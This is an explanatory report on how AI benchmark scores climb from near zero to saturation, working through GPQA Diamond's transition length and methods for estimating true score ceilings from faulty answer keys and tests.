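# How fast AI benchmarks go from near zero to saturation, and what drives it

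## What a benchmark score is and why it follows an S-shaped curve

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right.

Scores on a new benchmark tend to stay near the bottom for a while, then climb quickly, then bunch near the top. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, finds that models move through the useful range of most benchmarks in one to three years. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, illustrates the quick climb in the middle. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2023, when GPQA was new, specialists with PhDs scored 65% on it and the best model scored 39%. Within roughly a year, models had passed the specialists.

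The length of such a climb matters because developers tie safeguards to measured capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework in which crossing a capability threshold triggers stronger security and deployment controls (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). In April 2026, for example, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" after testing and introduced safeguards for its deployment (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and adds that a few regulatory regimes are starting to turn some of these practices into legal requirements. Regulators have so far used training computation as a stand-in for capability. Safeguards take time to build, and if models go from hopeless to expert in less time than that, a rule that waits for the test result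 starts the work too late. OpenAI's framework makes some allowance for this, since its strictest tier also covers models "forecasted to reach" the critical level (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

### Two items and how testers score them

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The right answer is 76, because the list includes both 25 and 100. To score a model, the testers look at the probability it gives to each of the letters A to D, take the most probable letter as its answer and compare that with the answer key. Only the chosen letter affects the score, so a model that picks 76 by luck gets the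 same credit as one that subtracts 25 from 100 and adds one.

Coding benchmarks need a different method, because two correct programs can look completely different and comparing them with a reference solution would fail many good ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, which runs the programs instead. It has 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. One problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Positions are counted from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the function should add 5 and 7 and return 12. The model writes the function, a computer runs it on several such lists, and the problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

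A benchmark score depends on the scoring rule. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues presented, solved 28.8% of the problems when it had one attempt at each. It solved 70.2% when it had a hundred attempts at each and got credit if any of them passed. Scores from different times are comparable only if they use the same rule.

### Ten items and a steadily improving model

Suppose a benchmark has ten items, with difficulties of 4, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11 and 13 on a single scale. A developer releases a new model every three months. The first has ability 1, the next ability 2, and so on. A model solves every item whose difficulty is no greater than its ability, and fails the rest.

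| Ability of the newest model | Items solved out of ten |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 8 |
| 11 | 9 |
| 12 | 9 |
| 13 and above | 10 |

The first three models differ in ability, but all three score zero because even the easiest item is too hard for them. Around ability 8 and 9, each release solves two more items than the last. From ability 13 on, the models keep improving but the score can't rise any further. Ability grows by the same amount with each release, so the bends in the curve come from how the item difficulties are distributed. No item has a difficulty below 4 or above 13, and most are close together in the middle, as tends to happen when question writers aim at one level. If the ten difficulties had been evenly spaced, the middle of the curve would have risen in a straight line, still with a flat stretch at either end.

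A real model has some probability of solving each problem, rather than solving everything below a line and failing everything above it. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that the same version of Codex solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 (the problem about odd numbers) and 0.005. On a benchmark of just those three, the model would score about 36% on average. As a model improves, each of these probabilities rises gradually from near zero to near one, and adding many of them together smooths the steps in the table into an S-shaped curve.

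The same model can be near the top of one benchmark's curve and near the bottom of another's. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, whose problems go up to research level. GSM8K alone would show very little of the progress between those two models, because GPT-4's score was already close to the maximum.

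Item response theory puts test-takers and test questions on one scale. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this theory to whole benchmarks. Its formula uses an S-shaped curve to convert the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty into a score.

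Two assumptions in the illustration are questionable. The first is that a single number captures ability. The largest version of GPT-3 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, so what counted as "harder" differed by subject. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their one-number model is a simplification, and they find that Claude models do better than it predicts on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The second assumption is that ability rises at a fairly even rate, without which a curve that is S-shaped against ability would not be S-shaped over time. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line in data that ran to late 2025, but a sudden jump would steepen the curve on every benchmark then in its middle stretch.

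### Floor, ceiling and transition

The floor is the score a model gets with no relevant ability. On HumanEval it is zero, since random text does not pass the tests. On a four-option multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU it is 25%, and the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU in 2020. Epoch AI explains that a model can score below the floor when it fails to put its answers in the required form, because it then gets no points for questions that guessing would sometimes get right.

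The ceiling is the highest score a model could get if it answered every item correctly. It is below 100% when some items have a wrong answer key or a faulty test, because correct answers to those items get no credit.

The frontier score is the best score reached by any model released up to a given date, so it can never fall. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.1% on GPQA. The model's release didn't change the frontier score because stronger models had already scored higher.

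The transition is the climb of the frontier score from 10% to 90% of the range between floor and ceiling, and the transition length is the calendar time this takes. In the ten-item example, the range is zero to ten, so the transition starts with the model of ability 4 and ends with the model of ability 11, seven releases or 21 months later. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, the range is 70 points, and the transition would run from 32% to 88%. Leaving out the two ends keeps a few unusual items from determining the transition length. In the example, the last item alone takes another six months.

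### Three meanings of "saturated"

People call a benchmark saturated when scores are near the maximum, when models match humans, or when the score no longer separates the best models. These often happen at about the same time, which is perhaps why writers switch between these meanings, but one can happen without the others.

Human level is the least useful of the three markers because it depends heavily on which humans are tested. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 34.5% for online workers with no special training and estimated about 89.8% for experts, partly by educated guess. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, so it was already above human level if the untrained workers are the standard. Experts also make mistakes, so a model can match them and still have plenty of room to improve. Specialists scored 65% on GPQA, or 74% after discounting errors they identified themselves, which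 still leaves about a quarter of the questions unsolved.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* lists GPQA scores for successive Claude models of 68.0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 83.4% (Sonnet 4.5), 87.0% (Opus 4.5) and 91.3% (Opus 4.6). All four are above the specialists' raw 65%, though the comparison is rough because developers usually report scores on a subset of 198 questions called Diamond. On a test of that size, chance alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of three to four points. The rise from 68.0% to 83.4% is therefore far too large to be luck, but the rise from 87.0% to 91.3% could be. The benchmark still distinguished between models well after they had reached human level, and became less able to do so only near the top of the scale.

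A score near the maximum does not show whether a benchmark can still distinguish between models. The difference between 97% and 98.5% is clear on a benchmark of 10,000 items but could easily be chance on one of 100. A benchmark can also fail to distinguish between models that score far below the maximum. On FrontierMat, a benchmark of materials research problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% and GPT-6 Sol 51.4%, and *FrontierMat* (2026) reports no significant difference between them.

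Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call that last situation stagnation. They reserve "saturation" for benchmarks where the top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the ceiling, and this report does the same from here on. A stagnant benchmark can start to separate models again when a better one appears, but a saturated benchmark has little room left above the top scores to show a difference.

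Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29 of them. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce, and "high" corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. The count probably overstates how many benchmarks have top scores that are both close together and near the maximum. The index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which every leading model is stuck at 50% can qualify. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the index also treats a benchmark of 10,000 items as though it had 100, which makes some real gaps look like noise. The 29 benchmarks are better described as those on which the top scores have bunched together.

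MMLU is saturated by any definition. Several models now score above 90%, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score. It also warns against inferring too much from a missing score, since a developer may drop a benchmark because of cost or because the result is unflattering. Policy documents take longer to drop old benchmarks. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study of 60 benchmarks, points out that institutions often cannot update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

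Models that tie on a saturated benchmark can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this by having an AI judge compare pairs of models using only transcripts of correctly solved easy items. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder items. Their error was about a fifth that of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The method was less reliable across time periods. For example, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, released in early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering.

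## How to measure the length of one transition

The length of a transition is the number of months between the dates when the frontier score crossed the 10% and 90% marks. Deciding which scores belong in the same series is harder than counting the months, and can change the result by several months. GPQA Diamond, the 198-question version of GPQA, is a good benchmark to practise on because testers have run it on models from 2023 to 2026. With a floor of 25% and an assumed ceiling of 95%, its 10% and 90% marks are scores of 32% and 88%.

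### Fixing the version and the scoring rule

The set of questions has to stay the same throughout the transition. The full GPQA has 448 questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), Diamond keeps only those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so scores on the two don't belong in one series. Maintainers also revise benchmarks, so Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks.

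Smaller changes to a benchmark are easier to miss. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, but only 477 of the 500 tasks were run. Three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) reported 72.8% for GPT-5 and 76.3% for GPT-5.1, both on all 500. Comparing GPT-5's score from the first announcement with GPT-5.1's from the second gives a gain of 1.4 points, but the gain with both models run on all 500 tasks was 3.5.

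The next choice is whether models may use tools such as web search. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.1 scored 25.7% without tools and 42.7% with search and a Python interpreter, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025). GPT-5.2 scored 34.5% without tools. Giving the older model tools therefore raised the score by 17 points, about twice as much as moving to the newer model without tools. A series that switches rules halfway would show a large jump even if the models had not improved. Scores with tools better reflect what a user can get done with a model. Forbidding tools allows comparison with models from 2023 and stops a model from looking up the answers to published questions. For GPQA, forbidding tools is more practical because OpenAI reports its scores that way.

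The number of attempts behind a score also matters. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports the mean, which is still a one-attempt score but less affected by luck. Some products instead explore several lines of reasoning in parallel and give one final answer. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes a "Heavy" version that works this way, and OpenAI sells a similar version of GPT-5 called GPT-5 pro. Grok 4 scored 87.5% on GPQA and Grok 4 Heavy 88.9% (Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records*), while GPT-5 scored 85.7% and GPT-5 pro 88.4%. In both pairs, only the parallel version passes 88%, so the end date of the transition depends partly on whether parallel versions count.

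Even with one attempt per question, newer models often use far more computation. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a ranking of 138 models and settings, GPT-4o used about 1,700 tokens (word fragments) per question and GPT-5.2 used about 23,600. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.4% using about 1,800 tokens per question. With its reasoning mode on, it used about 13,600 and scored 75.3%.

Letting compute rise tracks the best result anyone could get at each date, which shows whether a dangerous ability exists yet. Fixing the compute budget tracks what a given amount of compute can achieve, and so how many people could afford the ability. The two methods can give very different lengths. Among models that averaged under 2,500 tokens per question, the best GPQA score in the Vals AI ranking is 80.8%, so the transition would still be unfinished on that budget. That score is probably lower than the budget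 allows, because Vals AI tested few recent models with reasoning switched off. An affordable price can take even longer to arrive. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% at roughly 1/390 of what it had cost an early version of its o3 model to reach 87% a year before.

### Collecting scores and dates

Scores come from developers or from independent testers. An independent tester uses the same prompts and settings for every model, while developers often don't publish theirs. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with published ones for eight leading models and found no significant difference for any of them. This is some evidence against deliberate inflation, but the test was too weak to detect small differences. Seven of the eight published scores came from developers, and those were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. A gap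 of that size hardly matters for comparing models, but it can change whether a model has crossed 88%. Some gaps are larger. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to different test settings.

Each score also needs a date, usually the model's public release date, because anyone can check it. The date the developer finished the model would be more useful for safety purposes, since the company has the ability from then on, but developers rarely publish it. Using release dates distorts the length of a transition only if the delay between completion and release changes from the start of the climb to the end. If every model comes out four months after completion, both crossings move by four months and the length stays the same.

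Developers can also announce a score before they release the system that achieved it. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) reported a GPQA Diamond score of 93.8% for Deep Think, a mode that subscribers would not get for some weeks. Under a public-release rule, that score counts from the mode's release date.

Sorting the scores by date and keeping each new record gives the frontier score, or running best. This is biased upward because every score contains some luck, so when several models are close to a threshold, the first to cross it is likely to be one that got lucky. The bias grows if the series takes the best of several settings for each model. For example, Epoch AI lists Claude Sonnet 4 four times on GPQA Diamond, with scores from 67% to 79%. Using the highest score is fine under a rule that allows any setting, as long as the same rule applies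 to older models.

### Rescaling the scores

Call the score s, the floor f and the ceiling c. The rescaled score is

r = (s − f) / (c − f)

so that r is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling, and the transition runs from r = 0.1 to r = 0.9. The ceiling is harder to set than the floor, because someone has to find out how many answer keys are wrong; for now 95% is an assumption.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, considered it best to set floors and ceilings by hand, but too much work for 3,765 benchmarks. Instead they measured each improvement as a share of the distance between the first reported result and the best one so far. This works for comparing jumps across many benchmarks, which was their purpose. It's a poor way to measure the length of a transition, because the latest record always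 counts as 100% and every climb looks finished. In Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond data, which run to September 2025, the first score is 31% and the best is 87%. Measured between those scores, the climb from 10% to 90% of that range would take 17 months, which is much too short.

The 10% and 90% marks are a convention, and 20% and 80% would also work. The narrower band depends less on the exact ceiling, because scores are usually rising faster at 80% than at 90%, so a small shift in the mark moves the date less. The wider band covers more of the climb, including the early part, when a warning would be most useful. If the curve is logistic (the standard S-shape), it reaches a fraction r at a time proportional to ln(r / (1 − r)), measured from its midpoint. The 10–90 length is then proportional to 2 ln 9 and the 20–80 length to 2 ln 4, so the 10–90 length is about 1.6 times the 20–80 length.

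### GPQA Diamond from 2023 to 2025

The table shows the running best in Epoch AI's own test runs, rescaled with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%.

| Release date | Model | Score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2023 | GPT-4 | 31% | 9% |
| 11 July 2023 | Claude 2 | 35% | 14% |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | 24% |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 31% |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 49% | 34% |
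| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 41% |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 62% | 53% |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 77% | 74% |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 79% |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 84% |
| 5 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (update) | 85% | 86% |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% | 89% |

Claude 2 is the first model in the table above 32%, which puts the start of the transition at 11 July 2023. But GPT-4 missed the mark by only one point, and it scored 39% in the tests published with the benchmark. The GPT-4 in the table is also not the original version, which Epoch AI dates to 14 March 2023. The transition may therefore have started as early as 14 March. It probably didn't start earlier, since even the November 2023 and January 2024 updates of GPT-3.5 scored only 28% and 27%.

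The upper crossing is just as hard to date, because Grok 4 scored so close to the 88% mark. Epoch AI measured it at 87%. Vals AI measured it at 88.13%, or 174.5 of 198 questions, when the mark requires 174.2. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 came out later but scored lower in Vals AI's tests, at 85.6% and 86.6%. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to clear 88% comfortably, with 91.7% from Vals AI and 91.9% from Google. The upper crossing therefore lies between Grok 4's release on 9 July 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's on 18 November 2025.

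Given these dates, the transition took between 24 and 32 months, or 28 months give or take four.

The 20–80 band gives a rough check. GPT-4 Turbo crossed its lower mark, 39%, in November 2023, and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed its upper mark, 81%, in March 2025, almost 17 months later. Multiplying that time by 1.6 gives about 26 months, which is within the range.

Other assumptions about floor and ceiling change the result as follows, using the two independent testers' scores and the same uncertainty about the start.

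| Floor | Ceiling | 10% mark | 90% mark | Transition length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 31.5% | 83.5% | 20 to 25 months |
| 25% | 95% | 32% | 88% | 24 to 32 months |
| 25% | 100% | 32.5% | 92.5% | 31 to 35 months |
| 0% (guessing ignored) | 95% | 9.5% | 85.5% | no start date |

The choice of ceiling mostly affects the upper end of the transition. Changing it by ten points moves the 10% mark by one point and the 90% mark by nine, and frontier scores near the 90% mark were rising by only about a point a month. If guessing is ignored, the transition has no visible beginning, because every model in Epoch AI's data scores above 9.5%, including a small one that scored 13%.

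Later scores rule out a ceiling of 90% and suggest that even 95% is slightly low. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, which rescales to 102% with a 95% ceiling. A model can score above the true ceiling by choosing wrong answers that the answer key marks as correct, but a ceiling nearer 97% is the simpler explanation. That ceiling would raise the upper mark to 89.8%, which Gemini 3 Pro still reaches but Grok 4 does not, and the range would narrow to 28 to 32 months. The upper half of the original range is therefore more likely.

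### How exact a crossing date can be

Epoch AI gives a standard error of 2 points for Grok 4's score and 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Dividing an error in points by the rate at which the frontier score is rising gives the error in time. In 2025 the frontier score rose about one point a month, so an error of 2 points corresponds to about two months. In the second half of 2023 it rose over two points a month, so an error of 3 points corresponds to less than a month and a half.

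These standard errors mainly reflect how much a score might change on a different set of similar questions. They are therefore the right ones to use when estimating when models became able to answer questions like these. If the aim is to estimate when models passed 88% on these particular 198 questions, only the variation between runs matters, and averaging 16 runs removes most of it.

The frontier score also rises in steps, because it changes only when a new model is released. It went from 62% in September 2024 to 77% in December with nothing in between, so any mark from 63% to 77% gets the same date, 17 December. A developer may have had a 70% model in October, but it would not appear in the public record. The crossing date is therefore certain only to within the gap between two releases, which was four weeks at the bottom of the GPQA climb and 19 weeks between Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro.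 An alternative is to draw a straight line between releases. Using Epoch AI's 87% for Grok 4 and Vals AI's 91.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, the line passes 88% in early August 2025. This works for estimating the average pace of progress, but no ordinary single-answer model with that score came out on that day. The release date is better for judging when an ability became available.

### Transitions with a missing start or end

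Many benchmarks are too easy at launch to capture the start of the transition. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA at its launch in late 2023, which rescales to 20%. A series that begins at launch would show only that the transition took at least a year and a half. Running older models on the new benchmark, as Epoch AI did, can fill in the earlier scores while those models remain available. A first rescaled score above 10% indicates that the start is missing.

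The same problem occurs at the other end when a transition is unfinished. In September 2025, Epoch AI's table alone would have given a start in July 2023 and a best score just under the mark, so the correct entry was "more than 26 months". Leaving the benchmark out would have been wrong, because the slowest climbs are the most likely to be unfinished, and averaging only the finished ones gives too short a length. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, can combine exact lengths with such lower bounds.

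It is also risky to assume that a flat series has ended. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 score histories by shape, and 241 of them best fitted a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise. A flat line can also mean that nobody is testing any more. Only about half of their benchmarks had results from three or more different dates. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because it considers the benchmark saturated. This doesn't affect the measurement here because the climb was over, but if a tester stopped at 60%, the plateau would look the same as a lack of progress. Counting the new models tested in each period helps distinguish a lack of progress from a lack of testing.

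### Changes in the test setup

A change in the harness, the software that puts the questions to a model and reads its answers, can raise scores even when the models haven't improved. Epoch AI gives the November 2024 version of GPT-4o 48% on GPQA Diamond, and Vals AI gives it 54%. The best score in Epoch AI's series took nearly four months of 2024 to rise from 47% to 54%, so switching from Epoch AI to Vals AI partway through a series could look like several months of progress. A constant correction won't fix this, because the difference doesn't always go the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% with Epoch AI and 81% with Vals AI, although the two may have tested different previews of the model.

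Part of the difference can come from how strict the harness is about answer format. One small Mistral model scored 13% under Epoch AI's strict format rule, and a more lenient harness would immediately raise that score towards 25% or higher. Repairs to the tasks can have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis lists version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer work done by typed commands. This version fixes faulty instructions and test environments in version 2.0.

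Testers can catch all of these by rerunning a few old models whenever the setup changes. An old model hasn't improved, so any clear change in its score comes from the test. If the old models' scores stay the same, the series can continue. Otherwise, the tester has to either rerun enough old models to measure the whole rise in scores again or treat the new setup as a new benchmark with its own start date.

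## How to find the highest score a benchmark really allows

The 95% ceiling for GPQA Diamond was an assumption. Raising the assumed ceiling from 90% to 100% lengthens the measured transition by about ten months. Estimating the ceiling instead requires the share of items with a wrong answer key or faulty test, and the chance that a correct answer still gets credit on those items.

### The ceiling formula

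Call the share of faulty items e. Someone who answers everything correctly gets full credit on the sound items, which make up 1 − e of the benchmark. On a faulty item, they get credit only if their correct answer happens to match the wrong key. Call the probability of that g. The ceiling is then

c = (1 − e) + e·g

If 30 of 100 items are faulty and g is zero, the ceiling is 70%. With a floor of zero, the 90% mark is 63%, so a model with that score has finished the transition even though it appears to fail more than a third of the items. If g is 0.2, the ceiling is 76% and the 90% mark is about 68%.

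The value of g depends on the kind of fault. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes an MMLU question about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. Net exports fall, but GDP stays the same because consumption rises by the same amount. The keyed answer is that both fall, so anyone who knows the economics is marked wrong, and g is zero. If two options are equally good and the key lists only one, g is about a half.

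In coding benchmarks, the fault is usually in the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task about reading type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. A correct solution that uses any other name fails, so g is close to zero unless the model guesses or remembers the name.

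Tests can also check too little, which lets incomplete solutions pass. Correct solutions still pass too, so g is one and the ceiling doesn't change. Audits often count these tasks as "broken" along with tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, but only the latter belong in e.

### Telling a broken item from a very hard one

An item that every model fails may be broken or just very hard. Hard benchmarks tend to contain many broken items because their makers keep only the questions that current models fail. Suppose a team starts with 1,000 candidate questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key. If the models fail all 50 faulty questions and solve 90% of the 950 sound ones, the finished benchmark has 145 items. About a third of them are faulty, compared with 5% of the candidates. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds this effect in image benchmarks that keep only the pictures models get wrong.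 Humanity's Last Exam also excluded questions that existing models could answer.

The most direct check is to have an expert solve the question without seeing the answer key, but this is slow on the hardest benchmarks. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Reviewers therefore often read the question writer's solution instead, and miss errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers spent a few minutes per question. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, later compared the exam's biology and chemistry answers with the published literature and found about 29% of them wrong or misleading (The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

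A check that takes less work is to look for questions where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Independent mistakes would scatter across the options, so agreement suggests that the key is wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. In 69 cases, all 12 gave the same answer and the key had a different one. Experts could settle 63 of those cases, and the key was wrong in all 63 (EconoTimes). GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, was made in a similar way, by rechecking the problems that leading models had missed.

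Agreement is weaker evidence when it is less than unanimous or the questions are harder. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys of 612 medical questions without seeing the models' answers. A second AI reviewer, told to defend the key, checked every objection. On 94 of the questions, all 12 tested models had missed the keyed answer and at least eight had agreed on another one. An objection to the key held up under review for 59 of these questions. On the other 35, the models that agreed may have chosen the same plausible wrong answer. The auditor is also a model, so it may share some of their mistakes.

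Even a panel of models often can't determine whether the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam is correct. *Theoria* (2026), which presents a system for checking AI-written solutions, submitted nine disputed answers to four AI judges. The judges consistently rejected the key in two cases and upheld it in one, while the other six remained ambiguous.

Comparing the answers of many models can also reveal faulty items. Stronger models are normally more likely than weaker ones to answer an item correctly, so if the strongest models miss an item that weaker ones get right, its answer key may be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for faulty items in seven benchmarks. Of the items their method flagged, 81% had a wrong label or no objectively correct answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag.

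All these methods miss errors. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had corrected 85 of the keys in Yue and Vance's comparison, but their unanimity test caught only 34 (40%) of them. We can use that detection rate to estimate how many errors remain. Yue and Vance found 29 new errors among questions that MMLU-Redux hadn't covered. If they caught 40% there too, that part of the benchmark has about 72 errors. Adding the 85 gives roughly 157 wrong keys in 5,406 questions, or 3%, and a ceiling near 97%. This assumes that MMLU-Redux found every wrong key in its own part.

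Detection rates for wrong labels don't carry over from one benchmark to another. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a pair of AI judges caught about two-thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator found in one part of ImageNet-Hard, an image benchmark, but almost none in ImageNet-A, another set of difficult pictures.

Audits that start from model failures also can't find a faulty item that every model gets "right", a limitation that *Jais 3* (2026) acknowledges in its own audit of Arabic benchmarks. Models get credit for such an error at first, but a better model could later lose points by answering correctly.

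### Counting the items solved at least once

If models have almost no chance of matching the answer key on a broken item, it will stay unsolved however often they try it, while a hard item may be solved occasionally. Running models many times and counting the items solved at least once therefore gives a lower bound on the highest possible score. This method works only if the keyed answers are very hard to guess. On a benchmark with four options per question, 16 runs of random guessing would get 99% of items right at least once. FrontierMath is suitable because its answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions.

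Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) ran GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems 32 times.

| Number of runs | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling of the runs added about one percentage point less than the doubling before. If that continued, GPT-5 would level off below 50%. As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none.

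Epoch AI then pooled these runs with 95 others by various models and found that 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved in at least one run. Most of the models could solve the same problems. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web and solved 14 problems that no other model solved. Epoch AI estimated that even with more runs of every model, the models would solve at most 70% of the problems.

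A sound problem can stay unsolved after hundreds of attempts. In Epoch AI's example, a model gets each of a problem's ten steps right half the time, so it would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem once. The method also can't separate broken problems from those beyond current models, so Epoch AI had to assume an error rate. It used 10%, which it considered conservative, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were sound but too hard.

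Repeated runs can also show that unreliable models, rather than errors in the benchmark, are keeping scores down. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on groups of four closely related, easy prompts. The five best models succeeded at least once in every group, but succeeded all four times in only 85.8% of groups on average. The best of the five managed 92.4%, which means that much of the others' shortfall must come from the models rather than faulty prompts.

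### Error rates in the hardest benchmarks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. It later audited 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that required details the task description didn't mention (OpenAI). OpenAI chose the tasks most likely to be faulty, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the 500. If the tests for the other tasks accept correct solutions, the highest score the benchmark allows is about 84%.

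OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken. Panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which suggests that the highest achievable score is about 70%.

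But that count includes tasks whose tests check too little. The engineers identified this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Leaving those tasks out reduces e to 23–25% and raises the ceiling to 75–77%. The subtraction is rough because many tasks had several faults. Any faults in the 445 tasks that the software didn't flag would lower the ceiling again.

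Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*, using outside experts, AI models and their own reviewers. They confirmed 668 as sound, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The number of revised items doesn't give the error rate directly, because some had only a wrong explanation, which doesn't affect scores.

The models' scores before and after the repairs allow a better estimate of the share of items whose question or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points on the text-only benchmark as a whole and 38 points on the changed items. If the gain came only from those items, they make up 10/38, or about 26%, of the benchmark. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the published results.

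The same results give a rough value for g. On the repaired items, GPT-5.2 scored 14% with the original questions and keys and 52% with the corrected ones. If it still got right every item it had got right before, about 28% of its correct solutions had matched the original key. For the other models, the figure ranges from 17% to 40%. With e at 26%, the ceiling is between 78% and 84%, and errors among the 689 uncertain items would lower it. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced the exam in its model capability index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

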